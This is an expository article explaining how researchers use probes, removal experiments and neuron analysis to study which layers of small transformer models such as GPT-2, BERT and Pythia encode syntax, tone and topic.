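# Which layers of small transformer language models encode syntax, tone and topic

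## Layers in a small transformer, and what syntax, tone and topic mean

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts words. It turns each piece of a text into a list of numbers, passes the lists through a stack of layers that all have the same design, and computes its prediction from the last layer's output. GPT-2 small, released by OpenAI in 2019, and BERT-base, released by Google in 2018, each have twelve layers. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, try to find out at which layers the lists hold information about a sentence's grammar (syntax), the manner in which it was written (tone), and its subject (topic).

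A popular view places syntax in the early layers, tone in the middle and topic in the late layers. This is a special case of a wider belief that networks represent simple features first and abstract ones later. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024), a paper about a teaching tool with over 490,000 users, states as background that early blocks "tend to capture low-level features" and later ones more abstract meaning, but does not test this.

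"Small" here means up to about one billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The leading commercial systems are much larger, but small models are public and cheap to run, and researchers still use them. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026), for instance, includes models of 160 and 410 million parameters.

### One sentence through GPT-2 small

The natural next word in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains much of how GPT-2 small makes this prediction. Across 100,000 sentences of this kind, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

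The text is first split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This sentence gives fourteen, one for each word and one for the comma. Rarer words are split into pieces, as in an example from Cho and colleagues where "empowers" becomes "em" and "powers". The model then looks up each token's embedding, a vector of 768 numbers, in a table and adds another vector of the same length that marks the token's position. The sum is the starting state of the residual stream, the vector that the model keeps for each token through all twelve layers. With fourteen tokens, the stream is a grid of 14 by 768 numbers, and its shape stays the same throughout.

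Each layer has an attention part and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). The attention part consists of twelve heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head computes weights over the tokens it can attend to, takes a weighted sum of information from their vectors, and adds the result to the token's vector. The MLP works on one token at a time. It expands the token's vector from 768 numbers to 3,072 hidden units, or neurons, applies a non-linear function to each, and shrinks the result back to 768 numbers.

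In the Mary sentence, counting the first layer as layer 1, heads in layers 1 and 4 connect the second "John" to the first and record that the name is repeated. Heads in layers 6 and 7 supply the same information less directly. In layers 8 and 9, heads at the final "to" use this information to reduce later heads' attention to "John". Heads in layers 10 and 11 then attend to "Mary" and copy the name into the vector at "to". After layer 12, a final matrix converts that vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Wang and colleagues counted 26 heads in this mechanism.

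### The update rule, and what becomes of old information

Call the stream entering a layer x. *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes a GPT-2 layer as two successive additions to it:

a = Attention(norm(x))

m = MLP(norm(x + a))

stream after the layer = x + a + m

Here "norm" is layer normalisation, which brings a vector to a standard scale before each part uses it. The rule adds to x and never replaces it, so after twelve layers the final stream is the sum of the embedding, twelve attention outputs and twelve MLP outputs, 25 vectors in all. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that what one layer adds therefore stays available to all later layers unless one of them deletes it.

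A graph of accuracy by layer shows where a property can be found, but not which layer produced it. For example, if a researcher finds the tense of "went" in the vectors at layer 9, that layer may have computed it, or the tense may have been in the word's embedding from the start and passed through the first eight layers unchanged.

It is less clear how often models delete information from the stream. The architecture has no delete operation, but *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that an MLP can remove a stored vector of unit length by writing its negative. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) found something similar in a trained four-layer model in the style of GPT-2. They measured how much of the output of one first-layer head, b, remained in the stream, s, with the ratio (s · b) / ‖b‖², which is 1 when all of it is there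 and 0 when none is. The ratio stayed near 1 to the end of the second layer. In the third, six of the eight heads wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 91% of the output. When the researchers hid the first head's output from those six, the ratio after the third layer's attention was 0.91 instead of 0.12, so the removal depended on the heads detecting that output. This result covers one head in one very small model, and Janiak and colleagues make no claim about how common the pattern is.

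Old information can also stay in the stream but matter less as later layers add other vectors. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) proposes a redesigned stream with an explicit erase step that removes stale content instead of leaving it "merely buried under later writes". Burial and deletion can look alike to someone trying to detect a property, because both weaken the signal with depth.

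### What a token's vector can know about its context

Before the first attention step, each vector holds only a token and its position. The word "watch" starts out the same in "they watch" and "my watch", apart from the position marker. MLPs cannot add context because they process one token at a time. Wang and colleagues note that attention heads are the only parts of a transformer that move information between positions. Elhage and colleagues point out that a model with no layers can at best learn which word tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". The embeddings therefore cannot encode any property that depends on context.

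Models differ in which tokens attention can reach. In GPT-2, each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it. The same is true of Pythia, a family of models that Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built for research, with public training data and 154 saved checkpoints per model. In BERT, each token can attend to tokens on both sides. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained it by selecting 15% of the tokens at random and having the model predict them from the words on either side.

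The sentence "The old man the boats" shows the difference between BERT and GPT-2. "Man" is a verb here, but only "the boats" makes that clear. In BERT, the vector for "man" can reflect this from the first layer on. In GPT-2, it can't at any layer because "the boats" comes later in the text, so only the vectors for later words can reflect the correction. A GPT-2 vector for "man" that seems to encode the wrong part of speech may reflect the most likely reading of "The old man".

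The models also have smaller architectural differences. Pythia runs attention and MLP in parallel, so both work from the same x, and the MLP in its first layer receives vectors with no context in them yet. In GPT-2, the first MLP comes after the first attention step. BERT, like the original transformer, normalises after each addition, so its stream is rescaled along the way and is not a plain sum of 25 vectors. These differences don't rule out comparisons between models, but a difference of one layer between GPT-2 and Pythia may not mean much.

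### Counting layers

The meaning of "layer 0" also varies between papers. Wang and colleagues use it for the first layer of attention and MLP, so the heads described above as being in layers 10 and 11 are in layers 9 and 10 in their paper. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, use 0 for the embeddings. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) lists the 160-million-parameter Pythia with 13 layers where Biderman and colleagues give 12, apparently because it counts the embeddings as a layer. It also calls the 768 numbers of the stream "neurons", a word that Ferrando and colleagues use only for the hidden units of the MLP. Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *LM Transparency Tool*, read the stream at two points in each layer, after attention and after the MLP.

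Researchers compare models with different numbers of layers by relative depth, which is a layer's number divided by the total number of layers, counting the first layer as 1. Layer 6 of 12 and layer 12 of 24 both have a relative depth of 0.5. Confusing this numbering with one that starts at 0 shifts a result in GPT-2 small by one layer, a twelfth of the model's depth.

The models below come up most often. The figures for BERT are from Devlin and colleagues, and those for Pythia are from Biderman and colleagues. Biderman and colleagues also list Meta's OPT-125M as having the same architecture as Pythia-160M.

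| Model | Parameters | Layers | Numbers per token | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 12 | 768 | left only |
| BERT-base | 110 million | 12 | 768 | both sides |
| BERT-large | 340 million | 24 | 1,024 | both sides |
| OPT-125M | 125 million | 12 | 768 | left only |
| Pythia-70M | 70 million | 6 | 512 | left only |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 12 | 768 | left only |
| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 24 | 1,024 | left only |
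| Pythia-1B | 1 billion | 16 | 2,048 | left only |

Some older papers list GPT-2 small with 117 million parameters, which was a counting error. More parameters do not always mean more layers. Pythia-1B is wider than Pythia-410M but has 16 layers instead of 24, so layer 8 is halfway through Pythia-1B and a third of the way through Pythia-410M. In the smallest models, many of the parameters are in the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. These tables hold nearly three quarters of Pythia-70M's parameters, and only about 19 million are in the layers.

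### Syntax, tone and topic

Start with a plain sentence and change one thing at a time.

- Original: "The surgeon closed the wound quickly."
- Different syntax: "The wound was closed quickly by the surgeon."
- Different tone: "The doc patched the gash pronto."
- Different topic: "The banker closed the account quickly."

Syntax is grammatical form, including parts of speech, agreement (one surgeon closes, two surgeons close) and which words depend on which. The second sentence reports the same event as the first, but "wound" has become the grammatical subject. Tone is how somebody says something. Every word in the third sentence has the same part of speech as its counterpart in the original, and the subject matter is still medical, but the wording is less formal. Topic is what a text is about, and changing two nouns moved the example from medicine to banking. Researchers represent topic either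 as a single label, such as "sport", or as a mixture of themes in different proportions.

Tone is the most loosely defined of these categories. It includes sentiment (positive or negative), emotion, formality and literary style, which vary independently. For example, "We regret that the service was inadequate" is formal and negative, while "loved it!!" is informal and positive. A result about sentiment is therefore weak evidence about formality.

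The rewrites make syntax and tone look slightly more separate than they are. The second sentence changes the syntax by using the passive voice, but it also sounds more formal than the original, because passives are common in contracts and laboratory reports. A classifier that uses a model's vectors to tell formal from informal text may therefore be relying on the passives. Syntax and tone overlap in the language itself, so using a different model would not remove the overlap.

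A single word's embedding can hold a clue to topic or tone before any layer has run, but the clue may be ambiguous without context. "Goal" appears in both match reports and business plans, so attention to words like "striker" or "quarterly" has to settle which topic it indicates. "Awful" is negative by itself, but "not awful" is mild praise, and in "an awful lot of fun" the word only adds emphasis. Experiments on different text could therefore correctly find sentiment at different depths in GPT-2 small, at the very bottom for reviews full of words like "awful" and several layers up for negated phrases.

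### Words, sentences and passages

Devlin and colleagues separate token-level tasks, such as picking out the names in a text, from sentence-level ones, such as deciding whether one sentence paraphrases another. A part of speech belongs to a word in its sentence, and a dependency to a pair of words. Sentiment usually belongs to a whole sentence or review, and topic to a passage. These differences don't by themselves establish the popular ordering, in which early layers encode properties of small units and later layers encode those of large ones.

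The architecture does not require syntax to be encoded in earlier layers than topic. A single head in the first layer can already average information over every token it can attend to, and an average over the words of a passage carries a fair amount of information about its topic. Some relations between words need more steps. Elhage and colleagues studied "induction heads", which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. These appeared only in models with at least two attention layers, because the second layer has to use the output of the first. A rough sense of topic could therefore come before a difficult piece of syntax, but experiments are needed to show whether it does in trained models.

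Because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, each token has access only to itself and the tokens before it. The first token of an article about football has no access to the rest of the article, at layer 1 or at layer 12, while the last token has access to all of it. A test of which layers encode topic therefore has to compare them at the same token position.

It also has to reduce many vectors to one. Some researchers average the vectors of all the tokens, and others use the last token's vector. With BERT, they can also use the vector of a special marker that starts every input, though Devlin and colleagues warn that it does not meaningfully represent the sentence without further training. The last token's vector is also imperfect in GPT-2, because the model uses it to predict the next word. By the last layer, the vector for the final "to" in the Mary sentence has to make "Mary" a likely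 next word, and any information it holds about the whole sentence is stored in the same 768 numbers.

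## What it takes to show that a layer encodes something

Researchers usually look for syntax, tone and topic with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property of a text from a model's internal vectors while the model stays unchanged. If a probe can distinguish past-tense from present-tense verbs using only the vectors at layer 5, researchers often write that layer 5 "encodes" tense. "Encodes" can mean that the layer contains the information, that the model computed it, or that the model uses it, and a probe's accuracy doesn't show which of these is true.

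### Training a probe

A researcher who wants to know which layers of GPT-2 small encode verb tense needs sentences with labelled verbs, such as "She walked home" (past) and "She walks home" (present). She runs each sentence through the model and saves the verb's vector, 768 numbers, at one layer. She then trains a classifier, called a probe, on most of the saved vectors and tests it on the rest. The layer's accuracy is the percentage of held-out verbs that the probe labels correctly. Doing this for the embeddings and all twelve layers takes thirteen probes and gives a curve of accuracy against depth.

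Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, ran this procedure on 25 models, including GPT-2 small and BERT-base. They predicted each word's inflection (past or present, singular or plural, and so on) and its lexeme, the base form that "walk" and "walked" share. Their linear probe is a ridge regression, whose weights come from a single formula:

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

Each row of X is the vector for one training word. Y has one row per word and one column per label, with a 1 under the correct label and 0 elsewhere. I is the identity matrix, and λ sets a penalty on large weights, which helps keep the probe from fitting chance patterns in the training words. For a new word with row vector h, hW gives one score per label, and the probe predicts the label with the highest score.

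Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used the other common kind, a logistic probe:

p = softmax(Ah + b)

Here h is a column vector, A holds one row of weights per label, b holds one constant per label, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Both probes are linear because each label's score is a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates, with a constant added in the logistic probe.

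When the model splits a word into pieces, Li and Subramani use the vector of the last piece, the only one in GPT-2 with access to the whole word. For whole sentences, *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) averages the vectors of all the tokens (mean pooling).

Pooling can create differences between layers. One test pair in Reblitz-Richardson's paper begins "She handed the finished report" and "She handed finished the report". In GPT-2's embeddings, these two strings would have the same average, because they contain the same five word vectors and the same five position vectors. They would also have the same last vector. A probe on the average or the last vector could only tell them apart by chance, so any success at layer 1 would look as if syntax had suddenly appeared. But the individual embeddings, taken together, already contain the full word order.

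### From a curve to a single layer

Choosing a layer from a curve of accuracy by layer requires a rule for reading the curve. For example, a hypothetical model might have accuracies of 80, 83, 84, 84.5 and 84.2% at layers 0 to 4, where layer 0 is the embeddings.

| Rule | Layer |
|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | 3 |
| First layer within half a point of the highest | 2 |
| First layer to reach 95% of the highest (80.3%) | 1 |
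| First layer to reach 60% | 0 |
| Average layer, weighted by gains | about 1.3 |

None of these answers misreports the data. Some of them are also unstable. If the embeddings had scored 80.4% instead of 80%, the 95% rule would have moved from layer 1 to layer 0. With 1,000 test words, an accuracy near 84% has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the half-point lead of layer 3 over layer 2 could easily be chance. (The layers share the same test words, which makes comparisons between them somewhat more precise than that.)

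The highest of many noisy estimates is likely to be inflated by luck, which is another problem with picking the peak. *One Mistake, Three Layers* (2026) calls this selection. It prefers an onset rule, which looks for the first layer where a signal appears and persists, but cites work showing that treating the first threshold crossing as the onset is also biased. When accuracy is near its ceiling at many layers, those layers can tie for the peak. *Refit the Probe* (2026) notes that the winning layer then changes with the random seed, and uses the half-point rule instead. Reblitz-Richardson reports both a peak and the first layer at 60%.

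The gain-weighted average comes from Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, the paper behind much of the belief that BERT handles grammar before meaning. They call it the expected layer. With Δ(ℓ) for the improvement in score from layer ℓ − 1 to layer ℓ, and sums running from layer 1 to the last layer,

expected layer = Σ ℓ·Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ)

The gains in the invented curve are 3, 1, 0.5 and −0.3, so the expected layer is (3 + 2 + 1.5 − 1.2) / 4.2, or about 1.3. The calculation doesn't use the starting score of 80%, so a property that a probe can read almost perfectly from the embeddings will still get a late expected layer if the small remaining gains come in late layers.

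Tenney and colleagues applied the formula to cumulative probes rather than single-layer ones. Their probe for layer ℓ receives a weighted average of all layers from the embeddings up to ℓ, and learns the weights. Δ(4) is therefore the gain from adding layer 4 to a probe that already has layers 0 to 3. In the invented example, the cumulative probe could give layer 4 almost no weight and stay at about 84.5%, which would change the last gain from −0.3 to 0 and raise the expected layer to 1.4. Cumulative probes are useful when information is spread over several layers or when later layers discard it, but their curves are not comparable with those of single-layer probes.

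Tenney and colleagues also computed a "centre of gravity", the average layer weighted by how heavily a probe with access to the whole model relies on each one. For many tasks in the 24-layer BERT-large, the gains were largest in layers 1 to 7, while the weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. They attribute the early gains to easy examples that can be resolved with shallow statistics. *Derivational Probing* (2025), which uses the expected layer to analyse syntax in finer detail, notes that the measure was meant to show a broad progression, not the exact layers at which a model builds a structure.

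### Is the information in the vectors?

Whichever rule a researcher uses, the step from a probe to a statement about the model rests on an argument with three parts:

1. The probe succeeds, so the information is present in the layer's vectors.
2. It is present because the model computed it.
3. The model uses it at that layer.

A probe's accuracy has to be compared with the score from always guessing the most common label. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained linear probes on the final vectors of BERT-base and got 93.5% for named-entity labels (person, place and so on) but only 76.0% for dependency labels, which give a word's grammatical role. Always guessing the most common label would score 86.1% on entities and 11.4% on dependencies. Compared with that baseline, the entity probe removes about 53% of the errors and the dependency probe about 73%, so the dependency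 probe gained more despite its lower accuracy.

A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself. If the vectors identify each word, a probe with enough training data can memorise that "surgeon" is a noun and "the" a determiner, even if the model doesn't represent parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang built control tasks to measure this. They assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random, so "surgeon" might be labelled an adverb wherever it occurs. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them word by word. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

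"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" tested probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent networks instead of transformer layers. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real part-of-speech tags and 71.2% on random ones, giving it a selectivity (the difference between the two) of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the larger one could have achieved this almost entirely by memorising. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only a tenth of a point. Dropout, the usual remedy, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, did not help with part-of-speech tags.

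Ranking layers by selectivity can give a different order from ranking them by accuracy. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read near the embeddings, so a probe there can rely on it more. The same might be true of the lower layers of GPT-2 and BERT, which would make early peaks for part of speech weaker evidence than they appear.

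Control tasks have also drawn criticism. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but a control task always gives it the same label, so the best solution is to memorise the labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that works by prompting the model and that scored 74.5% on random tags. It had the lowest selectivity in the comparison, but another test in the same paper supported the opposite conclusion.

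Selectivity is most informative when the real task cannot be solved from a list of words. In Li and Subramani's results for English lexemes, linear accuracy was between 80 and 100% in the early layers, but selectivity was close to zero in every layer. They conclude that surface correlations explain most of the accuracy. But the lexeme task nearly amounts to mapping each word form to a fixed label, which the control task also requires, so selectivity was likely to be low whatever the model does. Their inflection results are better evidence because many different words share a label. Selectivity there was between 0.4 and 0.6, on a scale where 1 is 100 percentage points.

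*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) avoids the subtraction by counting the bits needed to transmit both the probe and the labels it predicts. A probe that memorises thousands of arbitrary pairings takes many bits to transmit, even when its accuracy is high.

Linear probes are the safer default, but their failure doesn't show that a property is absent. They cannot detect some properties that depend on a combination of coordinates, such as one that holds when exactly one of two numbers is positive. Hewitt and Liang found a possible case in dependency edges, the links from each word to the word it depends on. The simplest probe (a bilinear one, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words) reached 89.0% accuracy, and one with two hidden layers reached 93.9%. But the control accuracies were 82.4% and 92.0%, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement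 came from ELMo. Across the models Li and Subramani tested, nonlinear probes were on average less selective than linear ones for both lexeme and inflection.

### Did the model compute it?

Because the residual stream carries the embeddings forward, a probe may find information that no layer computed. Tenney and colleagues report that 89% of part-of-speech tags were already correct at layer 0, their label for BERT's embeddings. If a probe scores 95% at layer 4, layers 1 to 4 account for at most six of those percentage points.

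A model with untrained layers is an even stricter comparison. Hewitt and Liang put an untrained recurrent network on top of ELMo's word embeddings, and a linear probe still labelled 96.3% of parts of speech correctly, against 96.6% at ELMo's trained second layer. Judged by accuracy alone, training that layer appears to have added almost nothing. But selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for the trained layer, so Hewitt and Liang think the trained layer encodes more than word identity.

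For sentences, the matching baseline is a bag of words, a classifier that sees which words occur but not their order. Reblitz-Richardson built test sets of paired sentences and weighted each word by how distinctive it is (TF-IDF). Word counts alone scored 80% on sentiment pairs, such as "excellent food" and "terrible food", and 59% on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Linear probes on OLMo-2 1B, an open model with 16 layers, averaged 97.6% on sentiment and 77.4% on syntax at the last training checkpoint in the series. The probes improved on word counts by about 18 points for both properties, although their raw scores differed by 20 points. Comparing only raw accuracy would have made sentiment look far better represented than syntax.

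A stronger check is to test a probe on different words from those it was trained on. Reblitz-Richardson did this for moral judgements, using pairs such as giving the last loaf of bread to a "hungry" or a "wealthy" stranger. The probe was trained on three types of sentence and tested on a fourth that shared almost none of the words that decide the judgement. It scored 84.8%, while a bag-of-words classifier scored 59.8%. The same design would suit tone, because a formality probe may only have learned to recognise slang.

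Researchers can also probe the output of one part of a layer instead of the whole residual stream. Li and Subramani compared the outputs of attention heads with the residual stream in BERT and several newer models. In the middle layers, probes recovered lexemes from attention outputs only about 20 to 40% of the time, against 60 to 90% from the stream. They recovered inflection from both at least 70% of the time. Much of the information about word identity that probes find in the middle layers therefore seems to come from earlier layers or from the MLPs. Even when a probe recovers a property from a head's output, the head may not have computed it, because heads also copy information from other tokens.

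### Does the model use it?

A model may carry information that has no effect on its predictions. Elazar and colleagues tested for this in BERT-base by removing a property from the vectors and measuring how much worse the model became at predicting words. They called the method amnesic probing.

A linear probe for a two-way property reads one direction w in the vector space. Subtracting a vector's component along that direction,

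x′ = x − (x·w / ‖w‖²) w

makes the probe's weighted sum zero for every word, so the probe can no longer tell the classes apart. Usually a new probe can still find the property along some other direction. Elazar and colleagues therefore trained another probe, removed its directions too, and went on until a new probe could barely beat guessing the commonest label. This procedure, iterative nullspace projection, can remove a great deal. For dependency labels it took out 738 directions from a space of 768 dimensions. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

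BERT normally predicts words with 94.0% accuracy in this setup, because the words are visible in the input rather than masked. Removing coarse part-of-speech information (noun, verb and so on) lowered this to 61.9%, while random removal lowered it only to 89.7%, so BERT's predictions seem to depend on that information. A probe could read where phrases start with 85.1% accuracy, but removing that information left word prediction almost unchanged, at 94.2%. Across six properties, probe accuracy did not predict how much removing a property hurt word prediction. Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but the phrase result clearly shows that a probe can read information the final prediction does not need.

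The size of the effects depended heavily on the removal method. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the experiments with two more precise methods. For each label, mean projection removes the direction from the average of all other words to the average of the words with that label. LEACE, a related method, is mathematically guaranteed to leave no linear information about the property. For dependency labels, both remove 41 directions, compared with more than 700 in the original experiment. The table gives BERT-base's word-prediction accuracy (%) after each removal. The first two columns of numbers are from Elazar and colleagues and the last two are from Dobrzeniecka and colleagues.

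| Information removed | Nullspace projection | Same number of random directions | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 7.1 | 12.3 | 79.5 | 86.8 |
| Fine parts of speech | 12.3 | 56.5 | 65.4 | 71.0 |
| Coarse parts of speech | 61.9 | 89.7 | 86.9 | 90.2 |

When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues reran nullspace projection, removing random directions did more damage than targeted removal for dependency labels and fine parts of speech, so that version of the test could not show that BERT uses them. With the two newer methods, removing the same number of random directions left accuracy at about 94%, and the results still show that BERT relies on all three properties. But the drop for dependency labels is now 7 to 15 points instead of 87, and fine parts of speech are now the most important of the three.

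These figures are for the final vectors. To find where in the model the information matters, Elazar and colleagues also removed it at one layer at a time and ran the remaining layers. Coarse part of speech mattered most at layer 11 of 12, where removing it caused a drop of 41 points, although a probe could read it with over 80% accuracy at every layer. This partly conflicts with Tenney and colleagues, who place part of speech in the early layers. When the word to be predicted was masked, as in most of BERT's training, the important layers were layer 3, its neighbours and layer 12. Where BERT uses part of speech therefore depends on whether the word is masked. These results also rely on the older removal method.

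Another weakness of removing a property at a middle layer is that later layers can restore it. When Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from any one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on the following layers lost only about 6 to 13 points. Nullspace projection removes what a linear probe can find, but later layers can apparently recover the property from nonlinear traces. A small effect on the output can therefore mean either that the output did not depend on the information or that later layers restored it.

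More recent work with other methods also finds that a probe can read information the model doesn't use. *Refit the Probe* tested a Pythia model on matching nested brackets. Removing a single direction had the most effect at layer 7 (of layers 0 to 11) and almost none at the last layer, where the probe was most accurate. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a true-or-false probe on a much larger model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, by breaking the model's vectors down into thousands of learned directions called features. The features most aligned with the probe overlapped by only about 12% with the features the output was most sensitive to. Removing features on both lists flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for the same number of features that only the probe used and 1% for random features.

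The gap between what can be read from a model's vectors and what influences its predictions also varies between models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that relations between a category and its members were readable in all four models tested but often had little influence on the words that Qwen3 14B predicted. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) found that steering, which adds a direction to the vectors instead of removing one, can fail in the same way in Pythia models of six sizes.

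### When every layer scores 95%

A simpler problem is that probes on small models are often highly accurate at every layer, with too little variation to show where the feature is encoded. In OLMo-2 1B, Reblitz-Richardson's probe for morally loaded wording averaged about 95% accuracy across the 16 layers after 4,000 training steps, and that average changed little over the next 32,000.

Reblitz-Richardson responds by measuring fragility, or how easily noise breaks a probe. After training the probe on clean vectors as usual, Reblitz-Richardson adds random noise to every coordinate of the test vectors, increasing its standard deviation σ from 0.1 to 100. The critical noise is the lowest σ at which accuracy falls below 60%. A high value means the classes lie far apart or many coordinates carry the distinction redundantly, while a low value means the probe was right by a small margin.

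Much of the apparent increase in noise tolerance with depth came from differences in vector size. After 36,000 steps, late layers tolerated noise of 10 and early layers only 1.4, about seven times less. But the vectors also grow with depth, from a typical coordinate size of 0.13 in the early layers to about 1 in the late ones, so noise with σ = 1 is nearly eight times as large as a typical coordinate in the early layers and about the same size in the late ones. When Reblitz-Richardson rescaled every layer to the same size, the ratio of late to early tolerance fell to about 2, and at 8 of the 37 checkpoints late layers were no longer consistently more robust than middle and early ones. The paper doesn't claim that the remaining factor of 2 is a real difference, since layers also differ in how their values are spread across directions.

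Fragility was more useful for comparing models at the same layer. Three copies of OLMo-2 1B were fine-tuned, one on fables and fairy tales, one on repeated moral statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and one on non-moral text. All three had a peak probe accuracy of 74 or 75%. The copy trained on repeated statements was the most fragile, even after correcting for scale, but its corrected difference from the fable copy was barely distinguishable from zero. So far, using fragility to find which layer encodes a property has mainly shown that a difference in scale can be mistaken for a difference in encoding.

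### Predicting the vectors from the text

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, turn the procedure around. Their encoding probe starts from known properties of a word and uses ridge regression to predict the model's vector for it. The score is the unexplained variance,

UV = (squared error of the prediction) / (total variance of the vectors)

which is 0 for a perfect prediction and 1 for a useless one. The researchers first fit a probe with all properties, then leave one group out and fit it again. The rise in UV is what that group contributes beyond the others. This deals with a confusion that ordinary probes cannot easily resolve. Most words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe for part of speech may really be reading the word. If part of speech added nothing once word identity was known, dropping it from an encoding probe would leave UV unchanged.

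Shen and colleagues tried this on BERT-base with about 180,000 tokens from audiobook transcripts. They represented words with fastText embeddings, which give a word the same vector in every context. They represented syntax with part of speech, dependency label, the depth of the sentence's grammatical tree, the word's depth in that tree, the word's position and the sentence's length. Leaving out either group raised UV, and leaving out the word embeddings raised it more. BERT's vectors therefore reflect something in the syntactic features that word identity doesn't explain. It is less certain how much of this is grammar, because one of the features is word position, which BERT receives directly as part of its input.

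An encoding probe also measures how much of the variance in a layer's activations a property explains, which is different from how easily the property can be read from that layer. Shen and colleagues found an extreme example in a speech model fine-tuned to recognise speakers. Ordinary probes could still identify speech sounds from its top layers, although phonetic features explained almost none of the variance there.

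Variance is an imperfect measure of importance, particularly in GPT-2. Li and Subramani found that a few directions in its middle layers account for over 90% of the variance, because some coordinates take unusually large values. Without rescaling, an encoding probe applied to those layers would mostly measure how well syntax or topic predicts those few coordinates. Shen and colleagues also warn that larger and richer feature groups have an advantage when groups are compared, and that the method is observational, so it cannot show that the model uses the information the probe finds.

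## What single neurons and sparse features respond to at each depth

A probe combines all the numbers in a layer's vector. Researchers can also study a layer one MLP neuron at a time by looking at which texts activate the neuron and what it adds to the residual stream. GPT-2 small has 3,072 MLP neurons in each of its twelve layers, or 36,864 in all.

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write the output of an MLP as a sum over its neurons:

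MLP(x) = Σ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ + b

Here x is the token's vector as it enters the MLP, kᵢ holds the input weights of neuron i, vᵢ holds its output weights, and b is a constant vector. The neuron's activation is f(x · kᵢ). The function f leaves large positive values almost unchanged and turns negative ones into zero or near zero. A neuron therefore adds a large multiple of vᵢ to the stream when x points roughly along kᵢ, and little otherwise. Because f acts on each neuron separately, training tends somewhat to give single neurons their own meanings. No comparable operation acts on the individual coordinates of the residual stream.

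### From activating texts to a description

Researchers usually find out what a neuron responds to by running a large collection of text through the model and keeping the passages that activate the neuron most. Geva and colleagues kept 25 per neuron. For one neuron in the fifth layer of their model, 21 of the 25 ended with the word "press", including "The player is able to press" and "Groening told the press". "Press" is a verb in the first and a noun in the second, so this neuron responds to a word and its activation reveals little about the part of speech.

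A neuron's strongest activations can be unrepresentative of what it responds to. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in the second of Pythia-70M's six layers. In a search of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations fell on the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe". But the neuron also responds to "prime factors" and many other unrelated phrases, which the top 20 activations do not show.

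A description of what a neuron responds to therefore needs testing on text that wasn't used to write it. Two useful measures are precision, the share of the neuron's activations that fit the description, and recall, the share of fitting cases on which the neuron activates. Gurnee and colleagues searched Pythia-6.9B for a passive-verb neuron and found one with high recall and low precision. It activated on every passive verb, but also on neighbouring prepositions and on participles that modify a noun, like "closed" in "the wound closed by the surgeon".

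The output weights give a separate check. Multiplying vᵢ by the model's final matrix gives each word in the vocabulary a score, which shows whether the neuron makes that word more or less likely to come next. Gurnee and colleagues did this for neurons that activate on punctuation at the end of a sentence. These neurons raised the scores of most capitalised words, especially ones like "Finally" and "However", and lowered the scores of most lowercase words. The lowercase words they raised most included "amazon" and "wordpress", so they probably also help with web addresses, where a full stop doesn't end a sentence.

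### Scoring a neuron's selectivity

With labelled texts, a researcher can score every neuron automatically. A common score is Cohen's d, the difference between a neuron's average activation on two groups of text, divided by the typical spread within the groups:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / s, where s = √((s₁² + s₂²) / 2)

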